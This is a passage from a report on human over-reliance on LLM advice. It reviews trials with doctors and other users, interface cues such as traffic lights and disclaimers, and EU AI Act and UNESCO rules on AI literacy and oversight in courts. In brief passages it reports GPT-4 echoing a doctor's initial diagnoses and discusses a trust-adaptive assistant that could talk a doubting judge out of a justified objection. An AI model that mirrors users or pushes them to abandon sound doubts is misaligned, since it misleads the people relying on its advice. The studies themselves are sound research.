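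Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to make doctors compare their reasoning with the AI's. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions but did not retrain it. The doctor and GPT-4 each assessed a written case. GPT-4 then produced a table of their agreements and disagreements, with a critique of every diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the table with GPT-4 before giving a final answer.

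Of the 70 American physicians in the trial, 27 saw GPT-4's assessment before giving their own and 43 gave theirs first. Those who saw GPT-4's assessment first averaged 85% and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it.

The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of 3 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), which is evidence against the idea that deciding first always helps. Everett and colleagues suggest that doctors find the AI more persuasive when they see its view before completing their own. This helped here because GPT-4 was usually right, but the same order could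 do harm with a worse adviser.

Reconsidering a case can also make doctors' answers worse. When doctors answered first and then consulted GPT-4, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

GPT-4's opinion was also less independent when the doctor went first. In a check of 29 cases from each group, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 had. GPT-4 seems to have anchored on the doctor's answer, so a doctor who takes its agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own diagnoses repeated. A tool of this kind should therefore produce its own assessment before it receives the doctor's.

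Everett and colleagues credit the design for the gains, because GPT-4 barely helped the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial, which used the same cases and scoring. The comparison is encouraging, but the two trials tested different groups of doctors. A firmer test would randomly assign doctors to the ordinary chatbot or the collaborative version.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

A tool can also show users which answers they should check more carefully. Qazi and colleagues had found in an earlier trial that trained doctors were vulnerable to planted errors. In 2026, they tested this approach with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard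 medical tests and a red, orange or green light rating the particular recommendation. The researchers call these two cues a behavioural nudge.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points per case. But the score also covers the three cases with sound advice, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rejecting errors and how much from accepting good recommendations more readily. The true effect could also be quite small, and the study is a preprint.

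The two cues should work differently. Information about ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so it can change how readily doctors accept advice but cannot help them identify which recommendations are wrong. In an earlier experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe, people followed an AI more when they believed its accuracy was high, although its real accuracy had not changed. The traffic light varies from case to case, so it could help doctors distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

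According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned for the software to set the lights by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Even a green light would carry a standard safety warning.

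Averaging the models' ratings can hide serious doubt about a recommendation. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, two models rate a recommendation at 100%, and the third rates it at 60%. The average is about 87%, so the light is orange, just as it would be if all three ratings were 99%. A doctor would learn more from seeing that one model's rating was much lower than the others.

The bigger risk is that all three models make the same mistake. Suppose each misses a given kind of error 20% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always failed on the same cases, the figure would be 20%, and the second and third models would add nothing. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text. GPT-5.1 was also both the adviser and one of the three raters.

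Planted errors may make the lights look more reliable than they would be in a clinic. When researchers put a mistake into a recommendation, the models rating it may well be able to produce the right answer. When GPT-5.1 makes the mistake itself, it is more likely to rate that mistake highly, and the other two models may be prone to the same error. A test of the lights should therefore include errors that GPT-5.1 made on its own.

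*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of misleading confidence labels. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on half of them and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. On some puzzles the label was helpful, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and on others this was reversed.

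Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with a helpful label, but by only 2 points with a misleading one. They accepted more wrong advice when it came with high confidence, and were much more likely to keep their own wrong answer when the right one came with low confidence. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so participants had little besides the label to judge the advice by. A doctor who knows the disease has a better chance of noticing when confident advice is wrong.

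Software can detect some errors without relying on another model's confidence. It can look up a cited judgment in the official register or a hadith in the named collection and mark anything it cannot find. JudgeGPT provides footnotes but leaves these checks to the judge. Looking up a case in a register avoids an LLM's misunderstandings, although it can confirm only that the case exists.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hints

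Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three cheaper changes in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions:

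- the advice alone
- the advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it
- the advice with highlighting on words the model was unsure of
- reasoning that led towards an answer without stating it

The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also relied less on good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

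Highlighting had the least effect and made people think less of the advice. It is also easy to misread. A highlighted word isn't necessarily false, because an LLM can be uncertain which of two synonyms to use even when the fact is right. An LLM can also produce a false name without any sign of doubt. Withholding the answer led people to rely more on themselves, but they took significantly longer. Bo and colleagues also found that in some situations, people's confidence rose more after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice than after doing so correctly.

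### Explanations and extra detail

An explanation could help users find the step where an AI went wrong, or just make its answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

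Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists assess whether GPT-4 was right.

Their figures only partly support this. The table compares cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right with cases where both were wrong. Discrimination (d') and readiness to accept (c) are calculated from the acceptance rates in these two sets of cases. For the list, accepting the advice means choosing the first diagnosis.

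| What GPT-4 provided | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% | 1.79 | −0.39 |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% | 0.32 | −1.00 |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | 1.84 | −0.41 |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave little or no explanation. They accepted them far more often when it gave a list of five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. These rates are only a rough guide, since GPT-4 was wrong on between four and seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and the cases it got wrong were not always the same.

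Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still performed better when the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But it had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That analysis left out the cases in which the format made the most difference to the advice, so it remains unclear how much the explanation itself helped.

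*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that extra detail can make people more willing to accept advice without helping them judge it. In the experiment, 240 people decided whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

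The extra verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. The ability to tell right advice from wrong barely changed, with a d' of 0.31 without the extra verdicts and 0.30 with them.

The change came entirely from cars on which the two extra verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the extra verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, participants rejected 25.0% of wrong advice if they could see the agreement and 37.5% if they could not. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed made almost no difference.

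All the verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. Three models from different companies, as in the physicians' trial, should be better evidence than one model answering several times. But a doctor who sees a green light may still read it as three independent opinions.

### Adapting the advice to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that changes its behaviour according to how much the user trusts it. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Participants worked through 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the assistant's advice. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant.

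Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted a diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of right ones, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced over-reliance and under-reliance together by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several experiments, most of which used a simulated assistant and had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people in each group. Forcing users to pause when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance.

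Courts would struggle to copy this. The assistant needed users to report their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict it well enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer each time, so their trust could follow the assistant's performance. A judge who never learns whether a summary was wrong might trust a tool without good reason, or might have a very good reason to distrust it. An assistant that defends its advice more strongly whenever a user doubts it could persuade that judge to drop a justified objection.

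### Which of these changes need a trained user?

None of these experiments randomly assigned both AI training and the change to the tool, so they cannot show whether trained users benefit more from the change. But the designs require users to do different things.

Software can make users decide before seeing the AI's advice, or make them pause, without any training in AI. But users need to know enough about the subject to make good use of the extra thought. They also need that knowledge to evaluate the AI's step-by-step reasoning. A radiologist may notice that a step contradicts the scan, whereas a patient may notice only that the explanation sounds thorough.

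The collaborative version of GPT-4 replaced some training, because its built-in instructions covered much of what a doctor would otherwise need prompting skills to do. About one in ten of its users had never used generative AI. But six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to assess the case first did not always follow the procedure. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, so GPT-4 had nothing to compare. A short demonstration, or software that requires doctors to enter an answer before continuing, could prevent this.

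Highlighted words and traffic lights are simple signals, but they probably still need explaining. Users should know that highlighting marks the model's uncertainty about a word, and that a green light means three models agree, not that anyone has checked the patient. All 72 physicians in the traffic-light trial had AI training, and the trial's registration required at least ten hours of it, including practice in evaluating an LLM's answers. The lights may work equally well for doctors without training, or those doctors may simply obey them, so the trial doesn't show that a hospital could replace its course with traffic lights.

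Also, changes to a tool protect people only while they use it. Some American federal judges have used ChatGPT in their work, but a court cannot change a public chatbot to show a traffic light or require the user's own answer first. A clerk who has learned to look up every citation can do so with a draft from any tool.

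## What training do regulators, courts and AI developers require or offer?

Courts are more likely to teach their clerks to look up citations if the law requires it. In the European Union, organisations that use AI must support their staff's AI literacy, but they decide the content and length of any course. International guidelines for courts are not binding. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to check the references that JudgeGPT generates, but the course that taught them how was voluntary.

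### The literacy duty in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, places duties on "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them in their work. A hospital that gives its doctors a diagnostic chatbot is a deployer, as is a court that gives its clerks a research tool. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to both groups since 2 February 2025.

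The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table compares Article 4 before and after the amendment, using the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | Old Article 4 | New Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
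| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level that staff must reach | "Sufficient" | No specific level for any individual |
| What public authorities must do | Nothing in this article | Support organisations, publish practical examples and recommend common objectives |

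The old wording required organisations to aim for a result, while the new wording requires only that they take measures. If a court bought a course that left its clerks no better at using AI, a critic could have argued under the old wording that the clerks' literacy was still insufficient. Under the new wording, the court could reply that it had taken measures.

The practical difference may be small, because the old version of Article 4 did not require organisations to measure their employees' knowledge of AI, according to guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI agency. Both versions require organisations to take account of their staff's experience, the context in which staff will use the system and the people it will affect. A court would have trouble showing that it had done this if it gave its clerks the same training that a shop gives its sales staff.

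The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, justifies the change on the grounds that strict obligations would not suit every organisation and would especially burden smaller businesses, and that AI literacy should be a priority regardless of legal penalties. That argument is stronger for a bakery with a chatbot on its website than for a court, but the new wording applies to both. The regulation also suggests that authorities could draw on two existing frameworks, one for citizens' digital skills and one for AI literacy in schools, though neither is designed for judges or doctors.

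The EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A clerk could be aware of the risk that LLMs invent cases and still be unable to recognise an invented case in a draft.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers staff and others who use AI on an organisation's behalf. It does not require anyone to teach the public, and people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. A fatwa council in the EU whose scholars use a chatbot for research would seem to fall under Article 4, but nobody would have to train a believer who asks the same chatbot about fasting.

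### What counts as compliance

Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German regulator, explains how organisations can meet the amended duty. They do not need a standard course, an external certificate or an AI officer, and authorities will not regularly check their plans in advance. The regulator suggests building up knowledge in three stages:

- the basics of data and AI, an overview of the technologies (including LLMs), and general opportunities and risks, for example through use cases or role play
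- the technical side of the AI that the organisation uses, its specific opportunities and risks, and its legal classification
- training for particular roles, with a technical, legal or ethical focus

The first stage resembles the text about ChatGPT that Estonian pupils read, which did not significantly reduce their acceptance of wrong answers. The second and third stages come closer to tool-specific training. The suggestions do not include practice in finding an AI tool's errors, but they are not binding or exhaustive, so a court could add such practice to the third stage.

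The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that organisations record the type, content and length of their training and who took part. It also recommends regularly evaluating the training, for instance to see whether it has met its objectives, and holding refresher courses when the AI or its use changes.

How much a court learns from evaluating its training depends on the training's objective. If the objective is for every clerk to finish an online module, an attendance list is enough, but that objective doesn't concern appropriate reliance. An objective that does is for clerks to reject at least eight out of ten invented citations and still accept nine out of ten real ones. To check this, the court has to test them on both kinds of citation.

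Organisations may have a legal reason to prefer attendance lists to tests of what staff can do. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and advises keeping records to prove compliance. If a court tests its clerks and finds that they miss many errors, a harmed litigant might use that result against the court, a risk it avoids by recording only attendance. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a poor result as evidence of good practice if the organisation acts on it.

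The guidance also presents AI literacy as a way to get the most from AI and to promote innovation. These aims are legitimate, but they make it harder to tell whether a course has worked. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the tool far more, which would count as success under the first aim but would not show that they had become better at avoiding harm.

The EU also collects examples of training for organisations to learn from. *Helping citizens understand AI*, published on data.europa.eu, describes a public repository of AI literacy practices gathered through two surveys. A court could find useful ideas there, but an organisation's description of its own course is not evidence that the course improves decisions.

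### Awareness of automation bias

The AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some tools for judges. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

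Few laws mention automation bias as directly as Article 14 does, but making users aware of it is a weak safeguard. A provider could try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning. In experiments, however, warnings had mixed results and seemed to work best where users could easily check the advice.

Overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is more demanding, because people can be fully aware of their own bias and still not notice that a summary has left out a witness. A provider could show that a system meets this requirement by giving typical users a mix of sound and flawed outputs and reporting how often they accepted each kind, though Article 14 does not require this test.

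Under Article 14, the deployer of a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces from a distance, may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

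A second person can help even if neither person has become better at spotting errors. The untrained user in the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If two such users check an answer independently and both have to accept it, they will accept 81% of right answers (0.9 × 0.9) and 36% of wrong ones (0.6 × 0.6). Their combined d' is about 1.24, compared with 1.03 for one user. But they also reject more right answers, and the benefit shrinks if the second person sees what the first decided or if both tend to miss the same errors. Article 14 does not require a second check for judicial tools, but a court could introduce one for the claims that do the most harm when wrong.

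### Trained overseers

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need (European Commission, *Article 26*). For a tool that drafts judgments, the overseer will often be the judge or clerk who reads the draft.

Article 26 contains the Act's clearest requirement for training. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated law, shows that the Omnibus left the wording of this requirement unchanged. But Article 26 does not define how much training is necessary or what it should cover. Even after a 20-hour course, the Pakistani doctors were still vulnerable to planted errors. A court could reasonably describe judges with that much instruction as trained without knowing whether they could catch errors in the court's own tool.

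Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include the tool's drafts, a court could have experts find the errors in a sample of drafts and then check which remained in the signed orders. This would measure judges' behaviour in real work without adding mistakes to it. The court should correct any order that still contains an error.

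The Omnibus did postpone these duties. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules for judicial tools and other systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Courts have 16 more months before the law requires trained overseers for these tools, although the weaker literacy duty already applies. A court could use that time to test a course on some of its staff before giving it to everyone.

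### Which judicial tools are high-risk?

The high-risk category covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar systems for resolving disputes outside court. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples of systems inside and outside this category. The first two columns of the table summarise some of them, and the third describes what a user would have to do to catch an error.

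| Tool | Status | What catching an error takes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk | Checking the facts, the law and the reasoning |
| Analyses a case and suggests how precedents apply | High-risk | Reading the precedents and searching for missing ones |
| Searches published case law and summarises it | Exempt | Reading the decisions |
| Improves the style of a judge's draft | Exempt | Comparing the two versions |
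| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt | Checking the file for anything the tool missed |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside the category | Checking the evidence for missing or misplaced events |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the category | Listening to the recording |
| Tells visitors to a court's website about deadlines and remedies | Outside the category | Knowing the procedure or asking the court |

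A tool's status depends mainly on how close its work is to the judge's decision. That is a sensible way to decide which tools need the strictest rules, but it does not account for how hard their errors are to catch. If a chronology leaves out a phone call that supports a defendant's alibi, the judge may never know about the call, whereas a clerk can find an invented precedent in a draft judgment in a few minutes.

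The European Commission recognises that errors in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights, but does not consider this enough to make a transcription tool high-risk. A tool that also summarised or selected the key arguments could be high-risk. Courts should therefore not use the high-risk category to decide which staff need practice in dealing with errors. Staff who use tools outside that category still come under Article 4.

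The Commission's examples also treat tools differently depending on when the judge uses them. A system that writes the first draft is high-risk, while one that checks a finished draft for missing facts can be exempt if it does not suggest how to resolve them. Judges who use the second tool decide first, so they are less likely to anchor on the AI's answer. The tool can still do harm if a judge takes a short list of missing facts as proof that the draft covers everything else.

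General chatbots are harder to classify because the law looks at the use the provider intended. The provider's instructions and advertising help to establish that use. If a judge pastes the facts of a case into a public chatbot and asks who should win, the chatbot is doing a task that would be high-risk in a specialised judicial tool, but its provider may never have intended it for courts. The high-risk rules may therefore give the least protection when a judge uses a public chatbot for such a task. A court can close part of this gap by covering public chatbots in its own rules and training.

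### UNESCO's survey and guidelines for courts

Many people who work in courts started using AI before their employers gave them any instruction. In a 2023 UNESCO survey of "judicial operators", 93% were familiar with AI and 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT for work (UNESCO, 2024). Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

Some later accounts misreport the last figure. *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, an article by the law firm OlarteMoure, states that only 9% had received AI training. But the 9% includes people whose organisation had issued guidelines and offered no course, so the share offered training by their employer may have been smaller. Some of the rest may have taken a course elsewhere. The survey does not show how many judicial staff had any training, or whether it helped them.

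ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* reports that more than 500 people from 96 countries responded, an average of five or six per country. The responses are enough to show that the problem is widespread, but they are three years old and too few to describe any one country's courts.

A majority of UNESCO's respondents wanted guidelines on AI, and UNESCO published a draft in 2024 and a final version in 2025. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as practical guidance for judicial institutions and individual judges. They contain recommendations and 15 principles, including transparency, security, human oversight and the ability to audit a system. UNESCO intends them as an international benchmark and a basis for national rules. They are not law, so a court has to train its judges only if its own country or judiciary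 requires it.

UNESCO also has training material called *AI Essentials for Judges*. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and African network advance AI in justice* reports that UNESCO presented the material at a workshop whose participants included Supreme Court justices, senior magistrates and directors of judicial institutions. They discussed the benefits of translation and data analysis as well as risks such as bias and opacity, and committed to adapting the material for national courses.

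By teaching trainers, UNESCO could reach many more judges than it could directly, but any weakness in the course would spread too. A national academy could therefore run a randomised test like the one described earlier before adopting the material. Counting the countries that adopt the course or the judges who complete it would measure only its reach.

Reports on AI in courts often measure success by speed. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* states that AI-assisted legal tools in Argentina have increased case processing by nearly 300%. Like the count of resolved cases in Pakistan, this figure, even if accurate, does not show whether the decisions were right.

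### Central rules and local rules

How a judiciary is organised affects who can make training compulsory. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a paper that shares its name with the Pakistani tool, compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States. It describes Brazil's judiciary as highly centralised. In 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice replaced rules from 2020 with Resolution 615. The resolution, which resembles the EU's AI Act, prohibits some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who served on the working group for regulating generative AI in the country's courts, so she knows the rules from the inside but is not a neutral observer.

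Brazilian courts also build their own generative AI systems to cope with what Ferrari and colleagues call the world's highest rate of litigation. A court that controls its tool knows when the model changes and can update its user training, whereas a court whose judges use a public chatbot has to find out about changes itself.

China also has national programmes, including a system that finds and analyses similar cases and drafts judgments. Chinese courts are also developing a national AI model for the judiciary. If every judge receives drafts from the same system, one error can appear in many courts, though a national academy could show every judge that error in the same week.

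The United States has a more fragmented system, with more local experiments and fewer AI tools built for courts. Federal judges set their own rules on AI for their staff, so a clerk may face different rules after moving between chambers. Local control has an advantage for research, though. If several courts planned to introduce the same course, they could introduce it in a random order and compare the early courts with the later ones.

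Instructing judges to verify AI output, as Pakistan's Supreme Court has done, also doesn't train them to do it. A rule can make judges look at the source, but they may need practice to notice errors.

### Microsoft's guidance and the developers' interest

Developers can address over-reliance by teaching users or by changing their products. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025), a technical report for Microsoft, takes the second approach. It draws on studies of what prevents people from relying on AI appropriately, and sets out three goals for product design. A framework based on these goals helps product teams identify and reduce the risk of over-reliance, using a process that Microsoft has applied to several of its own products.

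Vorvoreanu and colleagues wrote their guidance for people who build AI tools, so a doctor or clerk would benefit only indirectly, through a better product. But many training programmes could adopt their warning that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that teams must test them with users. The guidance also covers how researchers can assess over-reliance and the effect of these measures.

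Having GPT-4 list five possible diagnoses backfired, because the radiologists accepted more wrong ones. A hospital or court choosing a tool could ask the developer how often users accepted the tool's right and wrong answers, with and without each safety feature. A developer that had followed Microsoft's advice on testing should be able to answer.

AI developers that offer training have a commercial interest in wider use. Chinese doctors used ChatGPT far more after a five-minute lesson, and a company that sells AI would count such a lesson as a success even if the doctors accepted every error. A developer's course can still be good, because the developer may know more than anyone else about where its model fails, and it loses business when invented court cases embarrass its customers.

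A developer's interest in selling its product affects which results it has most reason to collect and publish. Course completions, certificates and satisfaction scores are easy to count and help to sell the product. A certificate shows that a person finished a course, and a rise in confidence shows how that person feels about using the tool. An independent body, such as a judicial academy or a medical school, could use a developer's free course and test it with its own set of sound and flawed answers. This would draw on the developer's knowledge of the model but let the independent body decide what counts as success.
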